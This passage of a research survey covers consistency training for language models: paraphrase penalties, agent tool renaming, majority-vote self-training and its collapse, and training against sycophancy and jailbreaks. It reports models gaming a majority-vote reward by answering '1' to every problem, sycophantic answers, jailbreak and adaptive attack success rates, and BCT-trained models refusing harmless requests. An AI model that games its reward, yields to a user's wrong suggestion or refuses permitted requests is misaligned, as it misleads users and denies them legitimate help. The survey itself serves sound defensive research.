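Sadrieh's other results suggest that these large reductions depend on the scoring. The reductions shrink to 25% on Llama3.2-1B and 35% on Qwen3-0.6B when the average includes only examples that the model answered perfectly under at least one phrasing. Under rank classification they shrink to 11% and 2%. Prompt-TIES may therefore have stabilised how the models word their answers more than which answer they rank highest.

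Training for consistency can also make a model consistently wrong. Sadrieh picked the six questions from COPA, a test about causes and effects, on which Llama3.2-1B's answers varied most after training on shuffled phrasings. The version trained with Prompt-TIES answered four of the six the same way under all seven phrasings. It got three of these right. On the fourth, it wrongly answered all seven times that a couple who got engaged then took some time apart.

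### Chest X-rays and a small classifier

Combining a penalty with labelled answers makes it hard to tell which of them produced the result. Sadanandan and Behzadan's X-ray model had collapsed to "yes" under the divergence penalty alone. They then trained it on 500 pairs of reworded questions with both the penalty and the ordinary loss on the correct answers.

On 158 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the question was reworded fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 82.3%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On 250 questions about X-rays from another collection, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

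Training with the ordinary loss on both wordings is plain data augmentation with paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report a run with that loss alone, so their results cannot show how much the penalty contributed to the drop in flips. The gap between the two wordings in the model's log-odds of "yes" also shrank by 80%, from 1.63 to 0.33. This suggests more strongly that the penalty had an effect, because the penalty, unlike the ordinary loss, directly trains the model to be equally confident under both wordings.

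In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) made the missing comparison on a much smaller model. The model sorted requests to a personal assistant into classes, so that the assistant could reuse a stored plan whenever a user repeated a request in new words. Consistency matters more than usual here, because the assistant can find the stored plan only if the model puts both wordings in the same class.

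The classifier had 22 million weights and trained on eight examples per class. On MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests, the penalty left accuracy and consistency about the same (91.6% and 89.4% without it, 90.9% and 89.0% with it) and raised training time from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. On a harder set of requests, the penalty lowered consistency from 66.5% to 58.8%. This result is weaker evidence because the classifier was about 22% accurate with or without the penalty, compared with 55% in Basu's main experiment on the same data.

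The extra penalty for disagreement within a class may have been largely redundant, because Basu's classifier already learns by pulling together the representations of requests in the same class and pushing apart those of different classes.

### Agents whose tools have new names

The strongest recent case for a special loss comes from agents, models that complete tasks by calling software tools. An agent reads a list of tool names and descriptions, and it should choose the same tool whatever the tool is called. Ordinary training can teach it to rely on the names. AgentLM-7B scored 78.9 out of 100 on a simulated shopping site with two actions called "search" and "click". Its score fell to 5.5 when Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, renamed the actions "find" and "press".

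A standard consistency loss does not fit this problem. If one list calls the weather tool "forecast" and another calls it "function_73", the correct outputs contain different words, and a penalty on the words would punish a correct choice. Tajdini and colleagues' method, CIPR, compares probabilities over actions instead. Because the researchers create the altered list themselves, they know which tools correspond, and they can match the two names before computing the divergence:

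KL( P(action | altered list) ‖ P(action | standard list) )

The distribution for the standard list is a fixed target during training. The penalty applies only to the choice of tool, including the choice to use none, while the ordinary training objective covers the details of the call.

The standard list replaces every name with a neutral one, such as "function_01", so the agent must read the descriptions. The altered list uses different neutral names, changes the order, and adds a worse version of each tool, such as one described as slower. The method computes the penalty in two ways. One changes the names throughout an existing response and compares the choices at each step. The other lets the agent write new responses to both lists and compares the average choices, because extra tools may require different reasoning.

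Tajdini and colleagues started from ToolRL, a reinforcement-learning recipe that rewards correct tool calls. They tested the agents on changes not seen in training, such as typing errors, misleading extra tools, and cheaper or faster equivalents of the correct tool. The table shows accuracy on the original tool lists, then average accuracy under these changes.

| Training | Names during testing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
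|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | Original | 73.3% / 40.6% | 84.8% / 76.4% |
| ToolRL | Neutral | 70.7% / 49.5% | 84.6% / 73.4% |
| ToolRL with altered lists | Neutral | 74.0% / 54.2% | 84.8% / 79.7% |
| The same with the penalty (CIPR) | Neutral | 74.9% / 56.1% | 85.0% / 80.7% |

Under the changes, CIPR beat ordinary ToolRL by 15.5 points on the smaller model and 4.3 on the larger. The penalty accounted for 1.9 and 1.0 of those points, respectively. Most of the improvement came from the altered lists and neutral names, which are forms of data augmentation and preprocessing.

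The penalty's contribution is small, but it appears where augmentation is weakest. On the kind of altered list used in training, the penalty gained 0.6 points on one model and lost 1.0 on the other. Its largest gains, of 2.1 to 2.7 points, came mostly from tests in which a cheaper or faster tool appeared under a new name, and training had never rewarded choosing such a tool. PPCL showed the opposite pattern, with closer agreement on its training tasks but no such advantage on new ones. This may be because CIPR's tests changed how a familiar task was presented, while Sadrieh's also changed the task.

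CIPR's advantage did not extend to every setting. In longer conversations with simulated airline and shop customers, the larger agent lost the least from altered tools, but the ordinary ToolRL agent with original names earned higher rewards in every condition. On the shopping site, CIPR raised AgentLM's score to 76.0 when the tools were named "find" and "press", but when "search" meant click and "click" meant search, the score was zero both before and after training. Deployed agents therefore still need software that translates real tool names into neutral ones.

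### When a special loss is worth adding

For a developer with labelled examples, training on several shuffled phrasings is the sensible first step because it needs no new loss code and usually improves accuracy. Any consistency penalty should beat this baseline, with the same phrasings and equally careful tuning. Comparing a penalty only with the untrained model exaggerates its value. Even in Elazar and colleagues' experiment, the training patterns alone produced nearly half of the gain in consistency.

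A consistency penalty is more useful where the ordinary loss gives no guidance. One such case is unlabelled data, which Li and colleagues used in their 2019 work on picture captions. PPCL and the X-ray loss don't use unlabelled data, because both require the correct answer to every training question. Another case is when decisions depend on the model's confidence. A clinic that refers patients when a model's probability of disease passes a threshold needs that probability to stay the same when the question is reworded, but training on "yes" and "no" labels doesn't require this.

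A program can generate exact equivalents of a tool list, and deployment will bring changes that no training set covers. Even under these two further conditions, the extra gain was one or two points, so small that confirming it requires repeated training runs. Basu made five runs per method, which is easy with a classifier that trains in seconds. Tajdini and colleagues trained each configuration once, and Sadrieh's significance tests account for chance in the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

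## Rewarding agreement between sampled answers, from 2024

Majority voting can provide a training signal without labelled answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues first used it as a decoding method, which leaves the model unchanged. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on solutions that reached its own majority answer. From 2024, researchers also trained models to favour solutions that match the majority answer over those that do not, so that a single sample becomes more likely to give that answer.

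The first of these methods reward agreement between repeated answers to the same question, not between answers to different wordings.

### Self-Consistency Preference Optimization

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, trained a model in rounds, without using any correct answers. For mathematics problems, a round works like this:

1. A language model reads four existing problems and writes a new one of similar difficulty.
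2. The model in training samples eight solutions to each problem, old or new, and the method counts the votes for each final answer.
3. The method drops the problem if no answer gets at least half of the votes. This also removes many generated problems that have no sensible answer.
4. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one.
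5. Training makes the preferred solution more probable relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to problems with a clear winner.

Suppose the problem is "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" and the eight samples split as follows:

| Final answer | Votes | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | 5 | One of the five solutions, picked at random, is preferred |
| £24 | 2 | None |
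| £6 | 1 | This solution is rejected |

The weight is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples:

w = (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5

A unanimous vote leaves nothing to reject, so the method then samples eight more solutions with greater randomness.

The loss for the pair is

−w log σ( β log [M(y⁺)/M₀(y⁺)] − β log [M(y⁻)/M₀(y⁻)] ) − (w/|y⁺|) log M(y⁺)

Here y⁺ is the preferred solution, including its reasoning, and y⁻ is the rejected one. M is the probability under the model in training, and M₀ is the probability under a copy of that model from the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, |y⁺| is the length of the preferred solution, and β is 0.5. The first term is a weighted form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. The second term is the ordinary loss on the preferred solution.

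At the start, M equals M₀, so the first term is 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35. If training doubles the probability of the £8 solution and halves that of the £6 solution, the term falls to about 0.20. The calculation doesn't use the fact that £8 is correct, so if five samples had given £24 and one £8, the same loss would have trained the model away from the right answer.

### Results with Llama-3 8B

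Prasad and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The table shows the accuracy of single answers. For ZebraLogic, they started from the chat version of the model and trained it on the test puzzles themselves, without the solutions.

| Training of Llama-3 8B | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
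| Ordinary fine-tuning on majority answers, two rounds | 56.7% | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| Preference pairs without weights, two rounds | 62.6% | 18.7% | – |
| Full method, one round | 61.0% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| Full method, two rounds | 63.9% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| Preference pairs based on correct answers, two rounds | 64.3% | 20.3% | – |

On both mathematics tests, the method scored within a point of training on correct answers. Most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from having a rejected solution to compare with, since the weights added only about one point.

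Raising the voting threshold makes the preference pairs more reliable but leaves fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues checked their pairs on MATH against the correct answers. With a threshold of 10% of the votes, the preferred solution was right 18 percentage points more often than the rejected one. At 70%, the gap was 68 points, but the number of pairs fell from 6,700 to 700. Accuracy after one round of training was 15.4% with the 10% threshold, 17.4% with 50%, and 14.8% with 70%.

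The share of votes for the most common answer rose with every round of training on all three tasks. The second round improved single answers but not the vote. The accuracy of a vote among eight answers fell from 71.5% after one round to 71.1% after two on GSM8K, and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. By then, training was mostly moving the model's single answers closer to the answer a vote would have given.

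### Replacing the vote with a debate

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, in which three copies of a model answer a problem, read each other's reasoning, and answer again before a majority vote. Solutions that match the majority answer are labelled as preferred and the others as rejected. The model can then be trained with DPO or a similar method, on prompts that include the other copies' reasoning.

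Self-consistency here is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one. Training raised it by up to 27.6 percentage points on GSM8K. When three copies of a Qwen model with 2 billion weights debated GSM8K problems, all three agreed on 13.4% of them before training and 43.4% after. Training with DPO also raised the accuracy of single answers on GSM8K, from 23.0% to 43.9% for the Qwen model and from 57.9% to 77.4% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

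Some of this improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the researchers' 256-token limit. In the Qwen debates, the share of responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. The researchers report that the gains persisted when they tested the models without the limit.

With DPO, training on the debate gave better results than training on the first-round majority vote in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, training on the debate gained 17.1 points, and training on the majority vote gained 3.7. The comparison changes two things at once, because only the debate version showed the model other copies' reasoning during training.

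The copies can agree after a debate and still reason differently. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) studied debates about medical questions, without training the models on them. Debate reduced the detectable contradictions between agents that agreed on an answer, but also made their reasoning less similar. A reward based only on final answers would not reflect this difference in reasoning.

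### Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

The reward can also compare answers to different wordings of the same question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) introduced Con-RAG, which does this for models that look up documents before answering. Rewording a question can change which documents these models find. On the TriviaQA question set, the documents found for two wordings overlapped by 32.5% on average.

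Con-RAG puts each question into six wordings and samples four answers to each. The reward for an answer o is its average similarity to answers for the other wordings:

r(o) = average of sim(o, o′)

To save computation, the method compares each answer with only three others, one from each of three other wordings. It measures similarity with BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases. Reinforcement learning then rewards whichever of the four answers to each wording best match the answers to the other wordings. This comparison is close to Pres and colleagues' consistency function φ, but it uses word overlap instead of a strict check.

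The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model judged whether answers to different wordings of a question gave the same information. Accuracy is the share of exact matches in the first four rows and the share of answers the judge marked correct in the last two.

| Dataset | Consistency before / after | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% / 91.3% | 56% / 77% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% / 73.6% | 37% / 45% |
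| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% / 77.8% | 28% / 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% / 72.3% | 8% / 23% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% / 72.7% | 74% / 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% / 59.3% | 61% / 59% |

In the first four rows, training also rewarded correct answers, so agreement alone did not produce those gains. In the last two rows, where answers run to several sentences, training used no correct answers, and consistency still rose by 10 and 6 points. The changes in accuracy in these two rows are small enough to be due to chance, particularly if the test sets had only about 100 questions, as the many whole-number percentages suggest.

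An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA tested the two rewards separately and together. Rewarding only correct answers gave 54.0% accuracy and 75.0% consistency. Rewarding only agreement gave 51.5% accuracy and 79.0% consistency, and using both rewards gave 60.0% and 81.8%. Adding the agreement reward to the correctness reward therefore raised accuracy by 6.0 points and consistency by 6.8, a larger gain than most consistency losses have produced when added to data augmentation.

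To discourage collapse on ELI5 and Natural Questions, where training used no correct answers, the researchers added a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

### When the majority is wrong

In reinforcement learning with majority votes, an answer typically earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it does not. Training then subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each answer's reward. Suppose five of eight solutions to the pen problem give the wrong answer, £24, and three give the correct answer, £8. Each wrong solution scores 1 − 4/7, or about +0.43, and each correct one scores 0 − 5/7, or about −0.71. The update makes £24 more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single question this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's top answer towards 1, whether or not that answer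 is right.

Across many questions there is an even easier way to earn the reward, which is to collapse to one answer for every problem.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, with 32 samples per problem, and tested it on problems from other competitions. On two of the collections, training with majority rewards worked about as well as training with rewards for correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy at first rose just as fast, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply. The majority reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with a few random words followed by the number 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

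*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%. Nearly every answer was 1, which was the correct answer to about 2.4% of the problems.

Wrong majority answers appear to be the main cause of the deterioration. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority answers with training that ignored the wrong ones. With all majority answers, performance improved and then dropped quickly, and the accuracy of those answers had been falling before the drop. Training without the wrong ones stayed stable. Some models are also more vulnerable than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under long training with majority votes.

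These results seem to conflict with Wilson's finding that wrong majority labels on different questions largely cancel out, but Wilson's other experiments help reconcile them. Flipping 20% of correct rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share according to response length changed it drastically. A habit of answering 1 is like the length-based flips because it repeats the same error across questions. Wilson's runs were also short, covering about 5,000 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 when its accuracy peaked.

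Before any collapse in Wilson's runs, majority rewards raised the accuracy of single answers on held-out MATH problems by 23.7 points, nearly as much as training on correct answers did (26.2 points). But the accuracy of a 64-way vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% when training on correct answers.

### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the collapse, one of which was to use the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable because the model could no longer change its own labels, and accuracy was about the same. In a different model, Wilson found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but the resulting update captured far less of what the model would have learned from correct answers. Fixed labels may therefore reduce the risk of collapse but slow training.

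Another remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers could select these problems without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how often the model gave its majority answer. The model did not collapse in three passes over the data, and it became about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. Its reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

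Other researchers changed how the vote works. *Self-Harmony* (2025) has the model reword each question and scores every answer by the harmonic mean of its vote shares under the two wordings:

2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

If one answer gets 80% of the votes under the original wording but 10% under the new one, its score is 0.18. An answer that gets 20% and 50% scores 0.29 and becomes the label, although it has fewer votes in total. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses reworded questions. On three Qwen models, its majority answers stayed about as accurate, while those from ordinary majority voting became much less accurate. Consistency across paraphrases can thus serve as a check on agreement between repeated samples.

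Two papers keep the vote but limit its influence on training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks the training signal on the words of the final answer, so training reinforces only the reasoning before it. Models trained this way stayed close in accuracy to models trained on correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives less weight to preference pairs from unreliable votes, much as Prasad and colleagues do.

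*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that safeguards that refine the vote still tie the reward to the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues' third remedy uses outside information by stopping training when accuracy on a small labelled set begins to fall. They held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, for this set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the held-back problems were enough to find a good stopping point.

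## Training chat models to ignore irrelevant cues, from 2024

When an irrelevant cue in the prompt changes a model's answer, the answer the model gives without the cue is a better guide than a majority vote. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user's stated view, is one example. A chat model may choose A when given only a multiple-choice question (the clean prompt) but B when the user adds "I think the answer is B" (the wrapped prompt). Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model fulfil harmful requests, fit the same pattern if the model refuses the plain request but answers the wrapped one.

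### Sycophancy as inconsistency

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) addresses cues that can change both a chat model's answer and the reasoning it writes out beforehand. On a clean prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote that an oil spill leaves plants with fewer nutrients. When the prompt favoured another answer, it wrote that the oil breaks down and leaves them with more. The model almost never mentions the cue, so a reader who sees only the second argument may find it convincing. Comparing the two arguments reveals the fault, so the paper treats it as inconsistency. Training then doesn't require correct answers or anyone to check the reasoning.

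Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. The model answers a clean question, and the method stores the whole response.
2. A program adds a cue that favours one of the answer choices, picked at random.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model to give the stored response to the wrapped prompt.

If y is the stored response, the loss is

−log p(y | wrapped prompt)

Despite its name, BCT uses the ordinary loss. It is data augmentation with pseudo-labels, and the model's response to the wrapped prompt does not appear in the formula. The random choice in the second step matters because a cue that always favoured a wrong answer could teach the model to avoid whatever the user suggests.

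Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, half of them with written reasoning. They used GPT-4 to generate 64 wordings of the cue. They also added 10,000 ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own responses, to preserve its general abilities. A control model was trained in the same way, but only on prompts without the cue.

### Results with GPT-3.5

The main measure, the biased reasoning rate, subtracts the errors that the model would have made anyway:

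P(suggested wrong answer | wrapped) − P(same answer | clean)

Before training, GPT-3.5 chose a given wrong answer 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when the user did not, a difference of 23 percentage points. The training data contained only this cue. The researchers tested eight others, on question sets the model had not trained on, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

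| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An irrelevant fact about a wrong answer | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| A wrong answer in the model's own previous turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
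| The outcome of a bet, when the question is whether it was wise | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Someone's argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT nearly removed the effect of the trained cue and cut the average effect of untrained cues by 16 points. The control accounts for 5 of those points, so about 11 came from the wrapped prompts. The full method, which varied the cue's wording, reduced the average effect of untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% when the cue had a single wording.

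The method was least effective against bias from the order of the options. Every multiple-choice question lists its options in some order, so no version exists without this cue, and the training gives the model no added text to ignore.

BCT also reduced coherent reasoning for wrong answers. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, without knowing which model had written them. The share that gave coherent reasoning for the suggested wrong answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

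General ability declined little. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control fell slightly further, to 61.1%, so the loss probably came from fine-tuning itself. There was a clearer side effect on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly. The model ignored cues it should have followed, and accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 45.0%.

Training the model to resist suggestions did not make its answers more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues asked 600 questions in ten wordings each and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. The entropy was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 bits for both the BCT model and the control. Developers who also want consistency across paraphrases apparently have to train for that too.

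### Why fixed training sets go stale

Developers can also reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks by fine-tuning on a fixed set of good responses. Irpan and colleagues argue that such sets go stale in two ways. If the developer changes its guidelines, training on the old responses still teaches the old policy (specification staleness). If a weaker model wrote the responses, training on them can reduce a stronger model's abilities towards those of the weaker one (capability staleness). BCT avoids both problems by taking its targets from the current model just before training.

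To test the second problem, they compared BCT with fine-tuning on older models' responses. For sycophancy, they reused the GPT-3.5 responses from Chua and colleagues. They also tried DPO, with the response to the clean prompt preferred and the response to the wrapped prompt rejected. Unlike BCT, DPO therefore trains on the difference between the two responses. They ran the experiments on four models from Google's open Gemma family and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's extended reasoning switched off.

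### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's activations (its hidden states, one for each token at each layer).

Before training, the researchers checked whether matching activations would help. While Gemma 2 2B processed a wrapped prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this change. Overwriting activations in only one layer gave 65%, so they decided to match all layers.

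ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. If h is the activation at layer l and token t, the loss is the average over layers and tokens of

‖ h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²

Here h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. If an activation had only two numbers, (1.0, 2.0) for the clean prompt and (1.5, 1.0) for the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25. Unlike BCT, this is a true consistency loss, because it compares the model's states under two prompts and falls to zero when they match. It uses no responses, so it has no targets that could become outdated.

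The loss covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share. For the wrapped prompt "A math expert usually answers (B). What is 2 + 2?", the shared ending is the question. The words of the cue have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and the model behaved erratically when Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position. At the start of training, a model that reads from left to right also has identical activations on both prompts before the cue, so the cue's influence can show only in the text after it. However, a cue at the end of the prompt leaves almost nothing to match, perhaps only the marker that closes the prompt.

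### Sycophancy in Gemma and Gemini

The first number in each cell is how often the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions, both in percent. For each method, the table gives the run that best balanced the two.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 / 61.0 | 70.4 / 76.9 | 62.1 / 65.9 | 67.8 / 81.4 | 86.0 / 90.3 |
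| Old responses | 61.8 / 52.8 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.0 / 60.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 89.6 |
| ACT | 64.0 / 58.6 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
| BCT | 61.7 / 61.6 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT each raised resistance by about 10 to 15 points and usually left accuracy the same or slightly higher. Gemini had less room to improve. BCT raised its resistance by 3.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2, while ACT raised resistance by 0.7 and lowered accuracy by 2.5. Irpan and colleagues combine resistance and accuracy in a harmonic mean. On Gemini, this score rose from 0.881 to 0.892 with BCT and fell from 0.881 to 0.872 with ACT.

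Training on GPT-3.5's old responses cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. This supports the argument about capability staleness, but GPT-3.5 was several generations behind. The harm was much smaller in the jailbreak experiments, which used responses from the previous model generation.

### Jailbreak results

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the WildJailbreak set that the model answered. A good defence lowers the attack success rate without making the model answer fewer harmless requests.

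| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 95.2 | 71.3 / 93.3 | 88.8 / 98.1 | 76.4 / 97.1 | 67.8 / 98.1 |
| Old responses | – | – | 3.9 / 81.9 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 11.2 / 87.5 |
| DPO | 2.2 / 88.6 | 1.8 / 88.5 | 20.8 / 91.4 | 5.6 / 76.2 | 3.5 / 63.8 |
| ACT | 16.9 / 93.3 | 13.5 / 95.2 | 72.4 / 100.0 | 56.3 / 100.0 | 52.2 / 95.2 |
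| BCT | 2.1 / 92.2 | 3.5 / 90.5 | 33.7 / 92.4 | 11.0 / 89.4 | 2.9 / 73.1 |

BCT was far more effective than ACT here, especially on the newer models. On a second set of jailbreak attempts, labelled by people, BCT cut the success rate against Gemini from 47.2% to 8.4%, while ACT cut it to 24.0%. However, the BCT model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, almost all of which it had answered before the training. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this, but they did not include any when they compared the methods.

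Training on old responses did better than BCT in some comparisons. It cut the attack success rate on Gemma 3 4B to 3.9%, against 33.7% for BCT, and Gemini answered more harmless requests after it than after BCT. MMLU accuracy after jailbreak training was lower with old responses than with BCT on all three models, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Fresh data is therefore clearly better than data from a much weaker model, but only slightly better, if at all, than recent data.

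BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, BCT training increased the distance between activations, and ACT training hardly reduced the BCT loss. Training Gemini with both gave nearly the same jailbreak results as BCT alone.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

BCT writes its target responses before training starts. The model learns each word after reading a target that has gone well up to that point. In use, however, it has to continue its own text, which may already have drifted towards the user's suggestion. Han and colleagues designed on-policy consistency training (OPCT) to correct the model on responses that it produces itself:

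1. The model in training writes a response to the wrapped prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and assigns a probability to each token of that response.
3. Training makes a token less probable where the model in training rated it higher than the frozen copy did, and more probable where it rated it lower.
4. The updated model writes new responses for the next step.

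With p for the model in training and p₀ for the frozen copy, the signal for token t is

δ = log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the user suggests C and the right answer is D. If the model gives C a probability of 0.6 with the suggestion and the frozen copy gives it 0.1 without the suggestion, δ is log 6, or about 1.79, and training lowers the model's probability for C. If the probabilities for D are 0.3 and 0.8, δ is about −0.98, and training raises the model's probability for D.

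These signals, averaged over many responses, add up to the KL divergence from the model in training to the frozen copy. Training with BCT minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction when its targets are random samples. BCT therefore penalises a model most for failing to give responses that the clean prompt would produce, and OPCT for giving responses that the clean prompt would rarely produce.

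Han and colleagues trained three models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then tested them on new questions from MMLU. Each cell shows the results for the untrained model, BCT and OPCT, in that order.

| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Biased reasoning rate | Same answer to both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 / 12.9 / 8.6% | 10.3 / 6.6 / 2.5% | 84.3 / 84.6 / 89.5% |
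| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 / 12.0 / 8.9% | 13.3 / 6.6 / 3.5% | 78.4 / 86.0 / 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 / 8.7 / 6.7% | 5.6 / 3.3 / 1.2% | 86.2 / 87.6 / 90.3% |

The paper's main text gives slightly lower ranges, with 6.7–8.6% sycophantic answers after OPCT and 10.9–18.1% before training. Most of the remaining sycophantic answers are ordinary errors. Qwen3-8B still chose the suggested answer 8.6% of the time after OPCT, but it would have chosen it 6.1% of the time without any suggestion. The effect of the cue itself fell by about three quarters on all three models.

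This test of generalisation is narrower than the one by Chua and colleagues because the cue was always a suggested answer, although the questions and wordings were new. The comparison also favours OPCT somewhat, since OPCT used four sampled responses per prompt at every step and BCT used a single stored one.

### OPCT against jailbreaks, and its cost

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded in 32–38% of cases against the untrained models, 0–4% after BCT and 0–1% after OPCT. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking program against each defended model. These adaptive attacks succeeded on at least 94% of requests against untrained models and at most 1.2% after OPCT. After BCT, they never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b but succeeded more often than the fixed jailbreaks against Qwen3-4B (16.9%) and Qwen3-8B (12.0%), although the main text gives lower figures for both Qwen models.

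The capability tests covered hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The results after training against jailbreaks were as follows.

| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
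| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

OPCT usually preserved more ability than BCT, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics after OPCT, which does not fit the paper's title claim of minimal degradation. BCT's collapse on gpt-oss-20b is not good evidence against BCT in general, because in the jailbreak runs BCT used a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's and made several passes over only 100 harmful requests.

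Sycophancy training was gentler. OPCT kept gpt-oss-20b within about 7 points of its original scores, while BCT lowered them by 15 to 35 points.

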